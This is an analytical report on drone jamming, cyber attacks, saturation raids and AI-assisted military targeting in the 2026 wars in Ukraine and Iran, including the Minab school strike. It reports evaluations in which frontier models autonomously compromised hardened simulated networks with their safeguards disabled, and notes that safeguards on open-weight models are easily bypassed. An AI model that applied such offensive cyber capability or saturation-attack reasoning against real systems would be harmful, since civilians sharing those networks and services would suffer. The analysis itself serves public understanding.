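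Onboard autonomy is another way around jamming, because the drone does not need a link to a pilot. Suppose skilled pilots hit the target with 60 drones out of 100 when the link holds, and drones that find their own targets hit with 30. If jamming cuts the link on 70 flights out of 100, the pilots get only 18 hits, while the autonomous drones still get 30. The two are equal when jamming cuts half the links. Better jamming therefore lowers the hit rate at which an army would prefer autonomous drones. But this comparison leaves out civilians hit by mistake, so a commander who judged weapons only by hits on intended targets could switch before the software was able to tell civilians from soldiers.

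Fibre-optic drones resist jamming while keeping a pilot in control until impact, and Steckler sees a growing number of them in Ukraine despite the work on autonomy. The pressure to replace the pilot with software is strongest beyond the cable's reach, where the other options are a mesh network or a satellite link that its owner can switch off. Fibre-optic drones are also spreading beyond Ukraine. A separatist group in Mali has used them, and the Atlantic Council cites reports of them among Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and the Chinese army.

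### Cyber attack in war

Jamming affects receivers within range of a transmitter. A cyber attack can reach a radar network, a power grid or a telephone exchange from another continent, but the attackers first need a way in, and the defenders may close it at any time.

American officials said little about such operations until the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named the military's cyber and space commands among the "first movers". He said their operations had disrupted communications and sensors and left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively" (quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran*, 2026). Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* reports that Cyber Command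 also disrupted Iranian missile defences in 2025, during the bombing of nuclear sites. In early 2026 Caine and President Trump hinted that it had helped to cut the power in Venezuela's capital and disrupt radars and handheld radios during the capture of President Maduro.

Caine gave no details of the networks or methods, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the cyber operations from that of the bombs that followed. Iran could still fight back, and went on to use attack drones against American forces. Cyber attacks also targeted civilian systems. Hackers, reportedly Israeli, broke into Iranian news sites and a religious calendar app to urge people to defect, and Jordan said it had stopped an Iranian cyber attack on the systems that manage its wheat stores.

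AI has sharply reduced the skilled labour needed to break into a network. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts without human help. Specialists had spent five months building and securing the network and left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attempt. In April the best model had completed an easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

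The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had disabled the model's safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses, no security team was watching. A country at war would have people looking for intruders and cutting off infected machines. Taking over an office network is also different from shutting down a radar just as bombers arrive. Attacking that kind of equipment is possible, though. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved the institute's simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

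In war, the low cost may matter more than the peak skill. At $168 an attempt, a state could try thousands of networks at once, with officers choosing the targets and software carrying out the attempts. Weaker states and armed groups may soon be able to do the same. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skill, and that their users can easily bypass the safeguards. If that gap held, such models would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. The institute cautions that it made the comparison before the latest jumps in skill and is not predicting whether open models will repeat them.

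### Effects beyond the target

Jamming and spoofing signals reach every receiver in range that uses the same frequency, including those in ambulances, airliners and fishing boats. Russian jamming and spoofing have also pushed Ukrainian drones off course and into NATO countries. Cyber attacks reach civilians through services they share with the military. If an attacker blacks out a capital to blind its air defences, hospitals and water pumps lose power too.

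Even precisely targeted disruption requires care. Before SpaceX cut off the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using, Ukraine had to list the terminals it approved, because many of its own units used ones that weren't officially registered. Without the list, those units would have lost their connections too. Few attackers have a similar list of everyone who depends on an enemy's network, so they are likely to underestimate the harm.

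### When a side cannot see or communicate

A government that loses its radar picture or contact with its forces has to guess why. The cause could be a broken cable, minor interference or the opening of a major attack. How alarming the loss is depends on how often attacks begin that way and how often systems fail anyway. Suppose a government puts the chance of a major attack today at 1 per cent, and then its screens go dark. With invented figures, Bayes' rule gives the following estimates:

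| Situation | Chance of a blackout if an attack is coming | Chance of a blackout if not | Chance of an attack, given a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers seldom blind their enemy first | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Attackers usually do | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| Attackers usually do, but interference is common | 80% | 20% | 4% |

The war against Iran probably moved other governments from the first row towards the second. An Iranian commander who took the blackout for the start of an all-out attack would have been right, and Caine later said publicly that disruption had come first. The third row resembles the front in Ukraine, where jamming is routine and a dead screen means little. The danger is therefore greatest between states in a crisis but not yet fighting, because a blackout there is both rare and frightening.

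A blackout also makes a wrong guess hard to correct. A government without radar cannot confirm that no bombers are coming, and one without communications cannot take a reassuring call or restrain its own units. Leaders who foresee losing contact may authorise local commanders in advance to fire on their own judgement. The side that caused the blackout may have meant it as a limited and bloodless step, in which case any escalation would be inadvertent. The danger is greatest if the interference affects nuclear warning or command systems.

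There is little direct evidence for this fear. The Starlink cut-off provides a partial test, and its results are fairly reassuring. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes slower decisions and poorer coordination among Russian troops. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected inefficiency but no collapse of command, because the troops still had military radios and fixed lines. Neither account describes units responding with rash attacks. But the Russians knew what had happened, since Ukraine's defence minister had announced the plan, and although they lost an internet service at the front, they could still detect incoming missiles.

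### Disruption in place of killing

The same episode supports the case for disruption. On 27 January 2026 Russian drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. The Star (2026) reports a widespread belief that one of them carried a Starlink terminal. Five days later SpaceX took that capability away without using force. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. A single day is a poor baseline, and weather or Russian planning may explain part of the fall. Russia had also been restricting Telegram, a messaging app many of its units relied on, but the new round of restrictions began on 10 February, too late to explain the fall.

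Disruption is also easier to undo than destruction. The enemy's radios work again once a jammer is turned off, while a bombed radar station takes months to rebuild and its crew may be dead. Leaders can therefore apply pressure and then relax it during negotiations. This works less well when a cyber attack damages machinery, erases data, or causes a power cut in which patients die.

The number of lives disruption saves depends mostly on what the attacker does next. In Ukraine, the cut-off seems to have prevented some attacks. In Iran, disruption enabled bombing that killed the supreme leader and several other senior officials in the first days of the war.

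## How large numbers of cheap drones change attack and defence

If jamming and spoofing don't stop a drone, the defender has to shoot it down. Every defence can engage only a limited number of targets at once, and an attacker who sends more drones than that saturates it. Cheap drones have made saturation affordable for armed forces that could not have paid for it with aircraft or cruise missiles.

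### How saturation works

Suppose *N* drones arrive together at a city. The defenders have enough missiles, guns, interceptor drones and crews to engage *C* of them, and each engagement succeeds with probability *q*. The average number that get through is then:

*N* − *q* × min(*N*, *C*)

Here min(*N*, *C*) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose the defenders can engage 100 drones and stop four out of five of those they engage. If 50 drones arrive, the defenders engage all of them and stop 40, so 10 get through. If 300 arrive, they engage 100 and stop 80, so 220 get through. The second attack is six times as large as the first, but 22 times as many drones reach the city.

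One in five additional drones gets through until the attack reaches the defence's limit, after which every additional drone gets through. Attackers therefore gain by saving drones for one large raid. If they sent the same 300 drones over three nights, 100 each night, only 60 would get through in total.

Decoys that the defenders can't tell from armed drones also become useful once an attack includes more drones than the defenders can shoot down. If the defenders can shoot down 80, then 120 out of 200 armed drones reach the city. If the attacker adds 100 decoys, the defenders waste a third of their shots on them, and about 147 armed drones get through.

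Real defences weaken gradually instead of failing at a fixed number of drones. A crew may have time for a second shot if it misses, but crews make more mistakes when the sky is crowded. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shot them down in the first week of Iran's attacks. The limit also depends on location, because interceptors around a capital can't protect a refinery 300 km away, so an attacker can look for a place where *C* is small.

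### Launches over Ukraine and Russia

Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, uses official data to track both sides' long-range drones. The anonymous analyst counts 6,421 that Russia launched at Ukraine in night-time raids in November 2026, with 96 to 707 in each raid. By the Ukrainian air force's figures, the defenders stopped 5,284 of them, or 82 per cent. Jet-powered drones were harder to stop. Ukraine stopped 73 per cent of the 2,809 that Russia launched, compared with 89 per cent of the rest, which were mostly propeller-driven. Jet drones made up 44 per cent of the launches but about two-thirds of the drones that Ukraine failed to stop. These monthly averages can't show whether the largest raids exceeded the defence's limit.

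In the model, a jet engine lowers *q*, because a faster drone is harder to hit. It probably lowers *C* too, since the drone spends less time in range of each crew. The trend continued into December. *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* (Vivdych, 2026) found that Ukraine stopped a smaller share of jet drones than of other drones for the third night running. But results vary a good deal from night to night. On 6 December Ukraine stopped 117 of 127 drones, according to UNN's *росія атакувала Україну 127 дронами* ("Russia attacked Ukraine with 127 drones").

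The threat has grown more than the total number of launches suggests. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports 5,131 launches in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys. Owl Insight thinks decoys were few by November 2026. If so, launches grew by about a quarter in eleven months while the number of armed drones roughly doubled.

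Forecasts have been too high, though. *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026) reported a warning from Ukraine's prime minister, but Owl Insight later counted fewer than half that many drones.

Only a small share of the drones Russia uses are long-range. Katola (2026), in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*, gives a daily total for one-way drones of all kinds, which passed 10,000 on one day in October. Russia launched an average of about 214 long-range drones a night in November, so nearly all the others must have been FPV drones and other short-range types. Ukraine built nearly five million drones in 2025, up from nearly two million the year before, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace.

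Ukraine may now send more drones deep into enemy territory than Russia does. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) ("In November 15,800 drones were shot down over Russia") adds up the Russian defence ministry's daily reports. The ministry claimed to have shot down 118 Ukrainian drones a day at the start of 2026 and more than 500 a day in November, with a record of 1,441 on the night of 16–17 November.

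Neither government publishes the number of Ukrainian launches, so nobody can calculate Russia's interception rate. Owl Insight considers the ministry's numbers heavily manipulated because videos keep showing targets being hit. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) finds that nearly half of the recorded Ukrainian strikes hit the oil and gas industry and that the attacks affected about 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. A refinery counts as affected even if it loses one unit for a week, so Russia lost a smaller share of its capacity than that.

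### What each side pays

Shooting down a cheap drone can cost the defender far more than the drone cost the attacker. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University compare a Patriot missile, at about $4 million, with a Shahed drone, at $35,000. The American LUCAS drone is similar in price to the Shahed, at $10,000 to $55,000.

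| Defender's weapon | Price of one | Compared with a $35,000 drone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | about $4 million | 114 times as much | Horowitz and Kahn |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 times as much | Horowitz and Kahn |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–4,000 | 6–11 per cent as much | CSIS |

Some interceptors miss, so the cost of each drone shot down is the interceptor's price divided by its chance of success. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their interceptor drones succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. At $4,000 per interceptor and a 60 per cent success rate, each Shahed shot down costs the defender about $6,700, less than a fifth of what the attacker paid for it. Interceptor drones therefore turn the large cost disadvantage of relying only on Patriots into an advantage for the defender.

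The Gulf states began the 2026 war without many such drones. IEMed (2026), a research institute in Barcelona, estimates that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) spent $20 to $28 on shooting down drones for every dollar that Iran spent on them. *Clear Warning*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, uses a similar ratio for drones, 28 to 1, and a ratio of 10 to 1 for missiles. Both drone ratios are far below 114 to 1, presumably because fighters, guns and cheaper missiles shot down many of the drones.

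The exchange ratio leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. Saudi Arabia's Ras Tanura refinery can process 550,000 barrels of oil a day, worth about $50 million at $90 a barrel. If a drone has more than an 8 per cent chance of stopping the refinery for a day, it is worth firing a $4 million missile that is certain to hit the drone. This calculation counts delayed barrels as lost, so the real break-even point is higher, but the defender can still be right to fire a missile that costs 114 times as much as the drone. RUSI notes that the ratio also leaves out the substantial damage to the attacker, Iran, in its production, other capabilities and reputation.

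The number of interceptors in stock can matter more than their price, because even a rich country can't buy missiles that haven't been built. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025 and hopes to reach 2,000 by 2027. By 2 March, the third day of the war, the UAE alone had reported 689 Iranian drones. Russia says it aims to build up to 1,000 Geran-2 drones a day, although its launches in November were far below that rate. President Zelensky said in early March that forces in the Middle East had fired more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had since 2022. Horowitz and Kahn point out that the United States might have to take missiles from Asia, where they help deter China, so a long drone campaign in one region can weaken deterrence in another.

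Ukraine built more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and by that December was receiving nearly 950 a day of the type designed to stop Shaheds. If 60 per cent of them succeeded, 950 interceptors could stop 570 drones, well over twice the average number Russia launched each night in November 2026. Even so, more than 1,100 Russian drones got past the defences that month.

The shortage must therefore be somewhere else. An interceptor is useful only if a sensor has detected the target, a trained pilot is ready nearby and the interceptor is fast enough. The Sting's top speed of 280 km/h leaves little margin against anything faster than a propeller-driven Shahed. CSIS considers the network of sensors, software and crews more decisive than the interceptors, and warns that even large numbers of interceptors can't be coordinated effectively without software to combine the sensors' data.

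### Iran's campaign in the Gulf

Iran answered the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 mainly by striking the Gulf states, several of which host American bases. CSIS recorded 1,206 strikes on 1 March, 867 by drones and 339 by missiles. The daily total then fell to between 190 and 392 for the rest of the week. Drones accounted for 71 per cent of the strikes over the eight days to 8 March.

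CSIS concludes that Iran used drones for steady, cheap pressure and missiles where it wanted speed or a more certain hit. Drones made up about 85 per cent of the weapons used in Saudi Arabia and in the UAE, which took 55 per cent of all the strikes. In Qatar, 68 per cent of the weapons were missiles. One drone recovered in the UAE may have been a Russian Geran-2, since its serial markings pointed to a factory in Izhevsk. Iran supplied the original design to Russia, and Russia may now be supplying drones to Iran.

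Iran's drone attacks slowed after the first week. CSIS counted 1,422 drones detected over the UAE by 8 March, or 178 a day. Aletihad's *UAE air defences engage 23 ballistic missiles, 56 UAVs* (2026) gives an official total of 2,141 by 4 April, which implies about 27 a day after 8 March. Iran kept firing salvoes until 22 April, according to RUSI, and for most of that time it launched far more drones than missiles. It struck the UAE again in May, and Bahrain and Kuwait in June. When fighting resumed at the end of August after a month's lull, the UAE intercepted another Iranian drone, according to the Associated Press report *United Arab Emirates says it has intercepted an Iranian drone* (Rising, 2026).

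The official numbers are a poor basis for an interception rate. The UAE counts the weapons that its defences "engaged", and an engaged drone may still hit something. Horowitz and Kahn say only that the defenders shot down most of the drones. Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026) attributes the 7,000 figure, which runs to 10 June, to the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the six-state regional bloc. That figure is hard to reconcile with Al Majalla's *UAE bears the brunt of Iran attacks in the Gulf*, which puts all Iranian launches in the first month at about 5,200, a fifth of them at Israel. Attacks had slowed sharply by then, and the Emirati drone count rose only to 2,260 by 4 May, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defence systems engage 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles* (2026). The bloc may have counted differently or rounded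 up.

The attacks killed few people for the number of weapons used. In the UAE, 2,662 missiles and drones had killed 13 people by 4 April. The economic damage was much greater. ACLED (2026), an organisation that collects data on conflicts, cites projections that a war lasting through April could shrink the economies of Qatar and Kuwait by up to 14 per cent. Drones caused only part of this damage. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's traded oil passed in peacetime, and threatened ships with missiles and mobile drone launchers. At the end of August, traffic through the strait was still very low, and oil cost about 25 per cent more than at the start of the war.

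Even a successful interception could do harm. JINSA (2026), an American security institute, reports that two drones approached the Ras Tanura refinery early in the war. The defenders shot down both, but debris started a fire and the refinery shut down as a precaution. Under the saturation formula, that attack would count as a complete success for the defence.

Iran's most serious military successes came when it combined drones with other weapons and good intelligence. On 1 March a drone, very probably a Shahed-136, hit an American operations centre in Kuwait and killed six service members. RUSI reports that small quadcopters are suspected of scouting the site first. Missiles and one-way drones together hit at least 12 American and allied radars. On 27 March another combined attack destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a flying radar worth about $280 million that was helping to fill the resulting gap in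 radar coverage. Each lost radar makes the next drone harder to detect, which lowers *C* for everyone the radar was protecting.

The United States first used LUCAS drones in combat in the same war. DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones 'remain ready'* reports that US Central Command confirmed launching them in the opening strikes but would not say how many. Brett Velicovich, a former American intelligence soldier who founded a drone company, thought the likely targets included Iranian factories that make Shaheds. The Arizona company SpektreWorks had developed LUCAS from captured Shaheds, and the drones went from the start of procurement to combat in about eighteen months. The episode shows that the United States can field a cheap long-range drone quickly, but it isn't possible to judge how much the drones contributed without knowing the number launched and the results.

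### Whether this is a revolution in war

Horowitz and Kahn use the term "precise mass" for the use of cheap, increasingly autonomous and accurate weapons in large numbers. For most of the past half-century, accuracy was expensive, so armed forces had to choose between a few precise weapons and many imprecise ones. A Shahed drone is accurate enough to hit a building, and a country can build thousands of them. Horowitz and Kahn expect precise mass to become as common in war as the machine gun or the tank.

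In 2022 Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in the journal *International Security* that drones had not revolutionised war. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and described air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces to be effective. They therefore did not give attackers a general advantage or make weak armies equal to strong ones.

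Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the drones. The earlier wars featured reusable drones such as the Turkish TB2, which cost millions of dollars, so an army can't afford to lose them every day. Such aircraft are still vulnerable, and RUSI reports that the United States had lost 24 MQ-9 Reapers over Iran by 10 April. The commander of a Shahed unit expects to lose every drone, so a defence that stops 80 per cent of them does not make the attack pointless. On this point the newer evidence favours Horowitz and Kahn.

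Calcara and colleagues' argument that drones need support has held up well. Iran's best results depended on scouts, missiles and, reportedly, Russian and Chinese satellite intelligence. Most drones sent without such support against an alert defence failed. Ukraine's interceptor drones also suggest that large numbers of cheap drones can help the defender as much as the attacker, though Russia's jet-powered drones have since offset some of that benefit.

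A revolution in war should also change who wins. Steckler reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, using software that sped up target selection, but achieved no strategic success. He compares the campaign with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a poor measure of progress. His finding applies more to fast, heavy bombing than to cheap drones. Most of what is known about the opening strikes concerns crewed aircraft, and nobody has published the share of strikes made by LUCAS drones.

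Iran's own campaign is a better test of precise mass, and the result was mixed. Its drones did not end the American attacks, and they turned Qatar, which had expressed regret when the United States bombed Iran in 2025, into a harsh critic of Tehran. But although Iran had lost its supreme leader and much of its air defence, six months later it was still fighting and still severely restricting traffic through the strait. Cheap drones seem to let a weaker state keep hurting a stronger one for longer, though neither Iran nor Russia has yet won a war with them.

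### What cheap mass does to escalation

A war that neither side can win quickly gives both sides more time to escalate. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* describes Russia's campaign as an attempt to gradually wear down Ukraine's ability to fight, repair, govern and negotiate. Such a campaign grows in small steps. Ukrainian attacks on Russia became four times as heavy in 2026, but the increase did not happen on any single night, and a government looking for a clear limit to enforce may not find one. Gradual growth can keep a war below the point at which the other side feels forced to respond drastically. It can also bring both sides, without any deliberate decision, to a level of destruction that either would have treated as a major escalation a year earlier.

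Drones also make it cheaper to strike deep inside a country. Long-range attacks used to require bombers or expensive missiles, and states with few of them saved them for important targets. A state with thousands of drones can attack refineries, ports and airports every night. The Russian ministry has reported shooting down Ukrainian drones over 54 regions in 2026.

The Gulf war shows how a state can use such attacks to send a warning. Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, describes early Iranian attacks on oil sites with one or two drones at a time. He thinks Iran was applying pressure in stages and warning that it would do worse if anyone hit its own oil industry. On 18 March Israel attacked Iran's South Pars gas field. Iran answered with strikes on Gulf energy sites that heavily damaged Qatar's Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefied natural gas plant. The Stimson Center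 attributes that damage to missiles, so the sharpest exchange over energy didn't depend on drones.

The saturation model implies an incentive to attack first. In the example, destroying 50 drones on the ground does little to protect the city from a raid of 100, because its defences would have stopped 40 of those 50 anyway. If the raid is 300 drones, destroying 50 on the ground prevents 50 from getting through. A government that expects saturation therefore has a strong reason to bomb factories, depots and launch sites before the drones take off. This incentive is strongest just before a war, when the enemy's stockpile is full and a first day like 1 March is still to come. If both sides have such stockpiles, each may also fear that the other is about to attack first for the same reason. Horowitz and Kahn say that the cost of interception explains why Iran's launch capacity was such a high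 priority for the United States.

It is less clear how well these strikes work. Unmitigated Wisdom, an anonymous compilation, reports that on 21 March the head of US Central Command said Iranian missile and drone attacks were down 90 per cent from their early peak. It attributes the fall to strikes on launchers and drone factories. But most of the fall in CSIS's figures came on the second day, which fits a planned opening barrage at least as well as the destruction of launchers. Eisenstadt also thought that Iran was saving resources for a long conflict. RUSI stresses that crews can launch Shaheds from mobile vehicles and that small workshops can build them, so an attacker can't expect to find every launcher and workshop. An early strike is therefore unlikely to disarm the enemy, but leaders could still start a war because they believe it will.

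The difficulty of destroying drones on the ground also reduces the pressure to act early in a crisis, because a state that can still launch after an attack doesn't have to use its drones for fear of losing them. A defender can reduce the pressure further by raising *C*. In the example with 300 drones, the ability to engage another 100 would stop 80 more, while the raid on the depot would stop 50. The extra interceptor drones would cost at most $400,000, plus the cost of crews and sensors, and could be used without bombing another country.

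## How software speeds up targeting, and what human approval then means

A country that wants to bomb launch sites and depots before the drones take off has to find, check and approve many targets quickly. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what American forces could strike before they had Maven, targeting software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. People still approved the strikes, but how much their approval meant depends on what they knew about each target and how much attention they could give it.

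### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, now covers every step from image to attack.

1. Collect. Maven puts drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more.
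2. Detect. Computer vision, the kind of recognition software that drones also carry, puts a yellow box around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and protected places such as schools and hospitals.
3. Propose. An analyst confirms or corrects the software's label, and the object can then become a proposed target.
4. Match. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
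5. Approve. An officer compares the options and orders the strike in the same program.
6. Check. New pictures of the target appear on the map, and the staff judge the damage.

The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), fixed targets such as bases and factories usually come from lists that American staff have compiled over decades, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Maven can still rank the fixed targets and match them to weapons, but it can draw a blue outline around a school only if its data identify the building as a school.

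Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Claude has supplied Maven's language functions since then, despite a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on its use. An analyst can ask the system questions in ordinary English and have it summarise documents. A former technology chief of the programme says language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, interpret an enemy's intent and suggest courses of action.

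Sources disagree about the extent of Claude's role in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents for Maven, and thinks language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions.

### What the numbers measure

Steckler reports that the American military processed fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, which raised the figure to 1,000, and that Claude then raised it to 5,000. CSIS gives the same tenfold and fivefold increases, but both accounts come from an unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so the figures are one insider's estimate.

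A target can be processed without being struck. The American total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day, which is 7 per cent of 5,000. The Washington Post (2026) reports 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day. Something other than software must have limited the rate, perhaps a shortage of aircraft, bombs or targets worth hitting.

| Period | American strikes or targets | Average interval | Source |
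|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | about 900 | 48 seconds | Vision of Humanity |
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | under 86 seconds | CSIS |
| To 11 March | 5,500 | about 3 minutes | The Washington Post |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 4 minutes | Steckler |

The 48 seconds at the top of the table is the average interval between strikes, calculated from the strike count in Vision of Humanity, not the time an officer had to consider each target. Most of the work on the first day's targets came earlier. Military lawyers scrutinise the standing target lists, and reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Staff also work in parallel, so if 100 officers each handle a different target, a strike can go ahead every 48 seconds while each officer spends 80 minutes on a decision.

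Staff time per target is a better measure of scrutiny. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. If the output was the same and people worked similar hours, each target received about a hundredth as much staff time.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but reports no test of accuracy. The best support for its conclusion is an estimate by Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, analysts could work 33 times as fast without spending less time on analysis.

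The reported gains are larger than that. If the same staff go from 100 targets a day to 5,000, they have 2 per cent of the old time for each target, and analysis alone used to take 3 per cent. Cukor's percentages are rough, and software may do part of the analysis better than a tired analyst. But if these figures are close to right, Maven has replaced some human judgment as well as clerical work.

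### Why people approve a wrong proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when better information is available. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in an experiment for their 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events shown on its gauges, which were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right but missed a few events and gave wrong advice about others.

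When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it. An officer using Maven could make both kinds of error, by assuming that a building without a blue outline is not a school or by accepting a yellow box around a farmer's lorry.

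Officers might take more care than students in a simulator, who risk nothing. In a 2024 experiment with a more military task, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Good training might therefore help, although the participants were members of the public and a short course could leave officers trusting AI too much.

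Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that officers may also miss errors because a tidy screen hides the source and quality of the data, and because a faster pace leaves less time to ask about them. Both reasons are plausible, but the article doesn't test them.

The best-known military case involves the American Patriot system, whose software classifies incoming objects and can fire by itself under a crew's supervision. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide what to do. A British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the jet's identification signal had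 probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment to show its crew the wider air picture.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down another friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi missiles in that war, so two of eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.

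The Tornado's crew died despite human supervision of the weapon, because the supervisors had almost no information except what the software showed them. They also had good reason to hurry, since a real missile would have killed them if they had waited. Officers who approve an attack on a building can usually wait a day, so any pressure to hurry comes from their commanders' plan.

### The school in Minab

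On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. In a letter published in July, two dozen Democratic senators cited a reported toll of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The senators wrote that, if the reports are true, no American military incident since 1991 has killed more civilians.

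The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures analysed by Amnesty International and cited by Air Force Times show that it was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The base was less than 100 yards away in 2026. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and it had its own website.

Investigators traced the mistake to outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which officers at Central Command had used to create the coordinates, according to preliminary findings that The New York Times (2026) obtained in March. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. But the analyst recorded them in a program that wasn't linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual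 entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again, and that senior commanders bypassed them. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

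Other checks were weak or missing. American doctrine includes target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for first-day strikes would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it. ProPublica reports that Trump administration officials had, the year before, sidelined a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian deaths.

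More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Investigators examined the role of AI, but officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. The evidence so far supports this view, because the false entry predated Maven's use in Iran by years and the only documented contribution by software was a correct warning.

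Maven may still have contributed indirectly. It speeds up matching a target to a weapon and ordering the strike, but an analyst has to obtain new pictures and compare them with old ones to verify a ten-year-old entry. When the later steps take minutes, verification becomes the slowest part, and a commander in a hurry would save the most time by skipping it. No published finding shows that this happened at Minab, though it would fit the sources' account of a rush for targets.

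More time for approval would not necessarily have saved the school. An officer who spent an hour reviewing a record that listed the building as a naval facility would have found nothing wrong. A second review catches an error only if it uses information the first lacked, such as a new photograph or the results of an internet search.

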